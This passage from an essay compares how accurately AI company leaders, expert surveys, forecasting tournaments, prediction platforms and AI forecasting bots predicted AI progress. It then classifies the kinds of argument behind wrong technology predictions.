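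Musk's forecast was the simplest and did worst. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and after his 2025 deadline passed he changed the date to the end of 2026. With less than a month left, he looks almost certain to miss that date too. He pushed back his dates for driverless cars in the same way.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel prize winners in most fields and can carry out long tasks on their own. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for naming a date at all, but wished that it had also predicted intermediate steps and thought the forecast unlikely to come true. Models have since come close to the description in mathematics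 and programming. Nobody has shown anything similar in most other fields, so the forecast will probably fail on a strict reading, though by much less than most researchers would have guessed when Anthropic made it.

### Money and inside knowledge

People who run AI companies have a reason to predict rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report. A failed forecast does them little harm, since few people check. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, because after publishing his essay he started an investment fund based on its view of AI.

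AI company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, because companies test new models for months before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see from public models alone. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher outside Anthropic, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and outsiders who dismissed this as advertising would have been further from METR's estimate than those who believed it.

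Inside knowledge helps AI company leaders predict what their next models will be able to do much more than it helps them predict how quickly other firms will change the way they work, because that depends on managers, budgets, regulators and habits that an AI laboratory can't observe. Amodei's forecast was roughly right for programmers at his own company but wrong for those elsewhere, and Altman was also wrong about how quickly other firms would change. Musk founded his own AI company in 2023, but his inside knowledge of its models did not make his predicted dates more accurate.

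Commercial interest can favour cautious claims. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at AI doubling the overall speed of progress. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

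## How expert surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms did

Company leaders choose what to predict and how to word it, whereas the organisers of a survey or tournament write the questions and put the same ones to many people. This makes the answers easier to grade than claims made in interviews. Respondents made few claims as wild as Musk's, but on AI since 2022 they have mostly erred by expecting too little.

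### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace, who had just corrected Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts, and several colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace's team asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 researchers replied. The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Each median below is the year by which the researchers, taken together, gave a milestone a 50% chance of having been reached.

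| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Still not done in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not yet |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 |
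| Drive a truck | 2027 | A handful of driverless trucks since 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

Scott Alexander's 2023 Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey and judged the overall timing "just right". That was fair as an average, but laundry and Angry Birds were later than forecast and essays were earlier. The Putnam result, which came after the article, was 25 years early. Only ten years have passed since the survey, so no milestone could yet be that late, and the largest errors so far had to be ones where researchers underestimated progress.

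Newspapers mostly quoted 2061, the median estimate for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2138. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same. The 77-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view. In the 2023 survey, the gap was still 69 years.

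Turning the replies into a single date also takes judgement. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and then combining the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of such machines by 2045 at 90%, 50% and 1%. The middle researcher's curve reaches 50% in 2045, but the average of the three probabilities that year is 47%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a later date.

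### The surveys after ChatGPT

Grace's team repeated the survey in mid-2022. Researchers still thought AI was years away from writing a good history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert could. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Researchers' forecast for machines that could do every task was still about 2060 in 2022, but moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers had learned something or had slipped into the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The survey dates fit learning better, because the median forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to about 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, while a habit of saying "twenty years" would have kept the distance constant. The surveys are not fully comparable, since the 2023 one covered six conferences instead of two and had about four times as many respondents.

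More than 1,000 researchers answered the next survey, in December 2024. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

A median of 2054 allows for an early success, but if the researchers thought the chance was about the same every year, it implies only a 4% chance within 21 months. A 4% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92. The researchers built such systems or studied them for a living. They may have been thinking of how slowly mathematicians solve these problems, which is a poor guide to how quickly a company could solve one by running 10,000 agents on it.

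### Olympiad gold at 2.3%

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on near-term events was correlated with any particular view of distant ones. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

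Four of them concerned how well AI would do on tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the standard was a gold medal.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
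| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the olympiad, the Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. If the other three probabilities are also treated as yes/no forecasts, the averages over the four questions are 0.82 and 0.58. The four questions are far from independent because one fast-improving technology determined all their outcomes, so the superforecasters' average arguably counts one large mistake four times.

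The experts' lead on AI may have come from optimism as much as knowledge. Experts also expected more progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. People who work on a technology seem to expect a lot from it, which helps their scores when the technology does well. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

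The tournament also provides the closest thing to a direct measure of how well non-experts forecast. The organisers put questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to ranking 97th in a group of 100. Participants had months to read and argue, though, and the public sample presumably spent much less time, so differences in effort explain some of the gap. Pundits also aren't typical members of the public. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any well-informed person can forecast about as well as a specialist.

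Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the existing trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancelled, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

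Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no connection with their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the rest. A good record on questions that close in three years is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

### Enthusiasts who underestimated the money

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the next year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

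| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
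| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts on AI tests to be mostly "on the money", which is a bit generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) mentions that OpenAI announced its o3 model part-way through the survey. The model scored 24%, so before 2025 began it had already passed the median that earlier respondents predicted for the end of that year, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. The overall median of 40% combines both groups' answers, and it came within a point of the actual result partly by luck.

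The revenue forecast was the worst. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an OpenAI figure that was four months out of date. The three companies' combined revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling that amount gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue rose 4.8 times. A group with some of the most aggressive views on AI therefore expected about half the revenue that came in. They also expected public worry about technology to grow five-fold, but it hardly changed.

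Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26. A fourth question, on persuasion, was voided because OpenAI dropped the category. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better on the survey than people who expected them later.

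### The panel and the seven-month trend

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public, so that changes in the answers reflect changes of mind rather than changes in who replied. More than half of its 76 computer scientists are professors.

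In the first results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to be a daily companion for 15% of adults. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about superintelligence. Experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 2027 forecast gives a Brier score of 0.81. Experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less, so a headline giving only the median could leave out experts whose forecasts were much higher.

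The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the time horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

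The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. That is close to extrapolating the trend, but the trend had sped up. At a doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Unless the experts had some reason to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, their two forecasts are inconsistent.

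Superforecasters were much less bullish than the experts in 2022 but have since become slightly more so. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2047, against 2050 for the experts. To qualify, an affordable system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. These dates assume that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which the experts see an even chance of such a system to around 2057.

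### Metaculus on AI

Forecasting platforms are well calibrated on the whole. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI has been one of the harder subjects for Metaculus.

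Open Philanthropy (2023) examined a tournament with prize money that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had been settled. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but Metaculus users had underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some questions had little to do with AI progress, such as those on the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Almost all the questions closed before ChatGPT had much effect.

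About 70% of the forecasts scored better than spreading the probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average score was 0.70, on a scale where that even spread scores 0, compared with Metaculus's average of 2.17 across all its numerical questions. When forecasters overestimated, they tended to do so by a wide margin. Results fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen in that middle range four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

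Metaculus forecasts can also change a lot over time. An early reading of the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), with 15 forecasters, had a median of 65.7%. The last estimate was 42.4%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. Someone relying on the early figure to plan a year ahead would have been misled because it was too high, whereas most AI forecasts of the time were too low.

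*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question from the users clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and no AI system had solved one by then. The same forecast would have been badly wrong with a deadline fifteen months later. A longer-range Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035 from just 17 people. It requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the September proof does not settle it yet.

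### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd published the broadest comparison of these groups, covering the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while researchers had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

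Todd is on the forecasting panel, so he was assessing his own predictions too, and he was fairly hard on himself. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% in September. The September score isn't strictly comparable with forecasts made before June, when Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October.

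He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his forecasts often fell midway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and adds two more will predict a score that is much too low.

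Revenue, like test results, mostly exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, whose authors thought events were running behind their scenario, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd guessed too high, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

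His verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. The panel answered fixed questions with numbers, but the leaders made loose remarks, and somebody had to decide which remarks to count and what they meant. A range of six to 18 months is also very wide. Scaled to Musk's March 2024 statement that AI would probably surpass any single person by the end of 2025, it means he would have until the middle of 2029. Amodei's statement about code is a better test because its 18 months have passed, and if he meant programmers in general, he has missed even the extended deadline.

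AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades more strictly and gets a much worse result for well-known people. It marked only one of five settled predictions as a hit, a forecast of olympiad gold. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human and Altman's about agents. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones. Its figures don't really conflict with Todd's, since the site counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near hit.

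### Five events side by side

A proper comparison of essayists with forecasters needs predictions of the same event made at about the same time, and the olympiad comes close to providing one. In early 2022, a few months before the tournament, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano published their disagreement about whether AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score is therefore at most 0.71, which is better than the tournament's experts and much better than its superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than all of them.

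| Event | Essayist or company leader | Survey of researchers | Tournament, panel or platform | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles drive themselves | Musk, 2015: in about two years | Trucks by 2027 | No match | Taxis since 2020 and trucks since 2025, in limited areas |
| AI draws five complicated scenes correctly | Alexander, 2022: within months | No match | Metaculus: 90% during 2023 | June 2025 |
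| AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2022: above 16% | No match (Putnam contest by 2050) | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem | Schmidt, 2025: rapid progress in mathematics; Marcus: "pure fantasy" | About 2054 | Panel experts: 10% by 2027 | September 2026 |
| AI is smarter than any person by end of 2025 | Musk, 2024: probably | Every task by 2047 | Superforecasters 1%, experts 9% for general AI by 2030 | Did not happen |

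No group was best on every topic. The researchers were far better than Musk on driving, and everyone was far better than him on general intelligence. The bullish essayists did best on mathematics, while the essayist and Metaculus were both too early on images, by a similar amount. The forecasts in the table also aren't exactly comparable. "Every task by 2047" is a median, "probably" is a hunch, and the 1% and 9% are the probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that general AI exists. It would be easy to pick five other events on which the essayists did badly.

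A fair contest between essayists and forecasters would need everyone to give probabilities for the same questions on the same day. Essayists have little reason to enter one, because they already have readers and a bad score could only lose them some. The subjects also differ. Tournament organisers need questions that close within a year or two, whereas columnists tend to write about whether AI will take people's jobs or make them less intelligent. Even if essayists were willing, it would take hundreds of questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly better one. Essayists should also be compared with individual forecasters, because the median of a crowd has an advantage that no single writer could match.

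In politics, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes close to the right design by comparing forecasts of the same events from political experts, Metaculus and three AI systems. However, one AI system gave its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July and so could take account of nearly six more weeks of news. Nobody has included newspaper columnists in such a comparison.

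### AI systems as forecasters

Software may make such contests much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

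Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised some serious objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its main point is correct and the institute concedes it. The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the institute compares them with newer AI systems using a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, with little chance to update their predictions, although they do better in teams. Some questions come from prediction markets, where a system can score as well as the market by copying its prices without adding any information, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

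Metaculus avoids the first problem by running new contests between AI systems, or bots, and ten paid human forecasters it calls Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the ten best bots as a team. Zero means a tie, and −20 means the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
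| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros have led in every contest, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring contest, a range that includes a modest win for the bots. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer. Extrapolating from the first four scores would have suggested that the bots would fall further behind.

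Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he changed his mind, partly because models had begun solving open problems in mathematics. He now works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a stake in the new view, but when he wrote the 2026 piece, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, where they compete with hundreds of people.

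Rankings of that kind depend on who is counted. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup, which puts it in the top 3%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Combining large numbers of bots doesn't help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Taking the median of many people's forecasts works because people make different mistakes, but weak bots built on the same few models probably make the same ones.

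Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, which is a stronger claim than Wilson's results support. He also says that nobody yet knows how good AI is at conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Essayists often make conditional forecasts about what will happen if companies adopt AI quickly or governments fail to act. These are hard to score for the same reason as the warnings about the Y2K bug.

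## Which kinds of argument went with wrong predictions

Six kinds of argument recur in writing about computers, and each has led to some correct predictions and some badly wrong ones. Essayists, unlike forecasters on Metaculus, have to give reasons for their predictions. If some kinds of argument usually led to wrong predictions, readers could discount predictions based on them without waiting twenty years for the outcome.

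A prediction can be wrong about direction, date or size. Metcalfe expected the internet to collapse in a year when it grew, so he had the direction wrong. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would become the best chess player in the world, but their date was thirty years too early. Krugman expected the internet to matter about as much as the fax machine, so he underestimated the size of its effect.

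### Inevitability

Nicholas Negroponte wrote in *Being Digital* that the digital age, like a force of nature, "cannot be denied or stopped". People who argue this way start from a pressure that nobody can remove, such as competition between firms or armies, and conclude that its result is inevitable. They usually leave out how strong the pressure is and what opposes it. Negroponte was right that digital technology would spread almost everywhere, but wrong that it would bring nations into harmony, because governments and parties used it for their own ends.

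Norbert Wiener thought machines would inevitably replace factory workers, and they did replace more than a million. He was wrong when he extended the forecast to the whole labour force and gave it a date.

Most inevitability arguments have no date, which makes them hard to refute and nearly useless for planning. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any year. Its chance of happening within ten years is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Within a century it is about 87%, and given long enough the event is close to certain. A writer could therefore be right to call it inevitable, even though a reader who prepared for it this decade would probably be wasting money.

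*More Powerful Than a Locomotive*, a chapter of the book *Future Hype*, treats inevitability and exponential change as the two most general myths about technology. "Myth" is too harsh for computing, where these claims have often been right about the direction of change.

### Thresholds

A threshold argument assumes that once one quantity is large enough, nothing else will be in short supply. Moravec and Kurzweil expected human-level AI to follow once cheap computers matched the brain's processing power. Hardware came close to Moravec's figure in 2022, but progress also needed enormous amounts of text and companies that could use thousands of chips at once.

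If a result needs several ingredients, which become available at times $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, it can't arrive before the last of them:

$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n).$$

A forecaster who tracks only one of the ingredients a technology needs can at best estimate the earliest date it could arrive, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. Vinge partly used hardware in this way, and he was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005.

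The argument works much better when the quantity measures the ability itself. In 1990 Kurzweil noted that chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved. He expected a program to overtake the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue won in 1997. Chess ratings are calculated from the results of games, so a program rated higher than the champion is the favourite to win, whereas computing power is only one of the things a program needs.

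### Feedback loops

The feedback loops that writers described were mostly real. People who lose their jobs do spend less, as the Triple Revolution committee argued in 1964, and a network does become less useful when people leave it, as Metcalfe argued in 1995. Both forecasts left out how much each round would add, how long it would take and what other loops were operating at the same time.

Suppose 100 people lose their jobs and cut their spending, and as a result another 50 people lose their jobs, then another 25, and so on. Total losses level off at 200. They grow without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. In the 1960s a tax cut and higher government spending also raised demand, and in the 1990s new internet users brought in money that paid for more capacity. Unemployment fell and the internet grew, so both forecasts had the direction wrong.

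Forecasts that relied on I. J. Good's loop, in which better machines design better machines, missed their dates for decades. In 2026, METR found signs that AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Good was right that machines would help improve machines, but how much improvement later rounds will bring is still unknown.

The missed dates were good evidence that the people who set them were unreliable forecasters, but they did little to show that the loop itself wouldn't work. Machines did very little AI research until the 2020s, so the loop had hardly started.

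### Measured trends

Extending a measured trend has the best record of the six kinds of argument, provided the forecast is about the quantity being measured. Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts in 1967 were about computing and communication, where Albright found that power was already rising and prices were already falling. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither individual experts nor superforecasters beat a rule that continued the existing trend.

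Arguments that extrapolate a trend usually give no reason to think that its causes will persist. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes harder once those causes change. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler listed speeds that people had reached: 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. The list implied that travel would keep getting much faster, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970.

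Critics can also predict the end of a trend too early. Gwern points out in *Technology Forecasting* that a trend can continue after one kind of hardware stops improving, because engineers may switch to another, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors.

A small error in a growth rate causes a large error in the size predicted for a given date, but a smaller error in the date predicted for a given size. If a forecast assumes that something doubles every seven months, it predicts about 380-fold growth in five years. If the doubling actually takes nine months, the growth is only about 100-fold, so the forecast is nearly four times too high. Growth still reaches 380-fold, but 17 months later than predicted.

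Forecasters have a much worse record when they use a measured trend to predict something nobody has measured. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years because hardware was steadily improving, although nobody knew how much intelligence a given improvement in hardware would produce. Similar reasoning sometimes works, as when Kokotajlo used the growth of language models in 2021 to correctly predict useful assistants by 2026.

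Sometimes better data was available. Luu notes that Kurzweil often plotted growth curves, but did not plot life expectancy when he predicted that it would soon rise by more than a year every year. The plot would have shown roughly steady or slowing growth. Kurzweil did plot transistor size, but he included one much older point from before silicon chips, which bent the fitted line upwards. Chip engineers at the time generally expected the unusually fast growth to be temporary.

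### Impossibility

Chomsky and his co-authors argued in 2023 that language models had defects no training could remove, but GPT-4 correctly interpreted their test sentence within a week. Critics who argue this way conclude that machines can't do something because one method can't. To justify that conclusion, they have to show that no other method would work and that nobody could improve the existing one enough.

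Gwern's main point is that a critic has to rule out every route to a technology, because the technology needs only one to succeed. Somebody who told the Wright brothers that their machine would never fly like a bird would have been right, but people flew anyway. If five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The real chance is lower when all five share an obstacle. Gwern accepts that an impossibility argument can succeed if a law of physics rules out every route, or if every route requires the same very difficult step.

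In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can match a mind, but his argument depends on an unstated premise. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains a true statement, called its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that people can see that such statements are true and machines can't. Armstrong and Sotala reply that he assumed a real program would behave like a perfect reasoner that knows everything its rules imply. Real programs may be more like people, who keep reasoning even when they contradict themselves. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. This is much more likely to be true, but it rules out very little.

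Dreyfus had the most success with impossibility arguments. He was right that programs working from written rules would not cope with everyday language, but he also suggested, wrongly, that researchers would need non-digital machines. Impossibility arguments have often been right about a method but wrong about machines in general. They also look correct until somebody does what they rule out, so a long run of success proves little.

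### From ability to social effect

Geoffrey Hinton expected programs to read scans so well that hospitals would stop needing radiologists. Some programs became very good at this, but hospitals hired more radiologists. His forecast relied on the assumptions that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals would adopt the programs quickly, and that the number of scans would not grow much.

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) advises forecasters to distinguish five claims: that a technology is feasible, that a prototype exists, that organisations use it, that customers buy it and that it changes the economy. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of coming true by some date, and each of the others has an 80% chance if the one before it does. The chance of all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%.

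Machines can gain an ability by any of several routes, but a large economic effect depends on every one of several stages succeeding. This partly explains why sceptics did badly when they predicted what machines would never do, and why enthusiasts did badly when they predicted what would happen to jobs and politics. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar impression, based on reading many old predictions but not on a systematic survey. Futurists seemed much better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but they were often too early and had little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

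Predicting a technology's effects from its abilities sometimes works. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketing a high score for automation risk, and the occupation later declined, though call blocking and rules against unwanted calls may also have contributed.

| Argument | Premise usually left out | A failure | A success | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | The pressure is strong enough to win soon | Negroponte: digital technology will bring harmony | Wiener: machines will replace many factory workers | No usable date; sometimes direction |
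| Threshold | Nothing else is in short supply | Moravec and Kurzweil: cheap computers as powerful as the brain will lead to human-level AI | Kurzweil: chess programs will overtake the champion by 1998 | Date, too early |
| Feedback loop | Each round adds enough, and nothing stronger opposes it | Metcalfe: the internet will collapse in 1996 | Good: better machines will speed up the design of machines | Direction for collapses; date for AI |
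| Trend, same measure | The forces behind the trend will last | Toffler: travel will keep getting faster | Kahn and Wiener: businesses will use computers widely | Size |
| Trend, used to predict something unmeasured | The two rise together at a known rate | Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Kokotajlo: useful AI assistants by 2026 | Date |
| Impossibility | No other method will work | Chomsky: language models' defects are permanent | Dreyfus: written rules won't cope with everyday language | Direction |
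| Ability to social effect | People adopt the machine, and demand doesn't absorb the saving | Hinton: hospitals won't need new radiologists | Frey and Osborne: telemarketing is at high risk | Size; sometimes direction |

### Hedgehogs and foxes

To measure how often a kind of forecaster fails, a study must also count the successes. The best-known such study is *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005), which draws on almost twenty years of scored predictions about politics and economics. It grouped people by how they thought, which is related to the kinds of argument they used but not the same.

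About 280 people whose work involved some forecasting took part in Tetlock's study, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book. For each question, participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored participants' calibration and how well they distinguished outcomes that happened from those that didn't.

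In Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions. Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* gives 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Qualifications, political views and access to secret information made no difference to accuracy.

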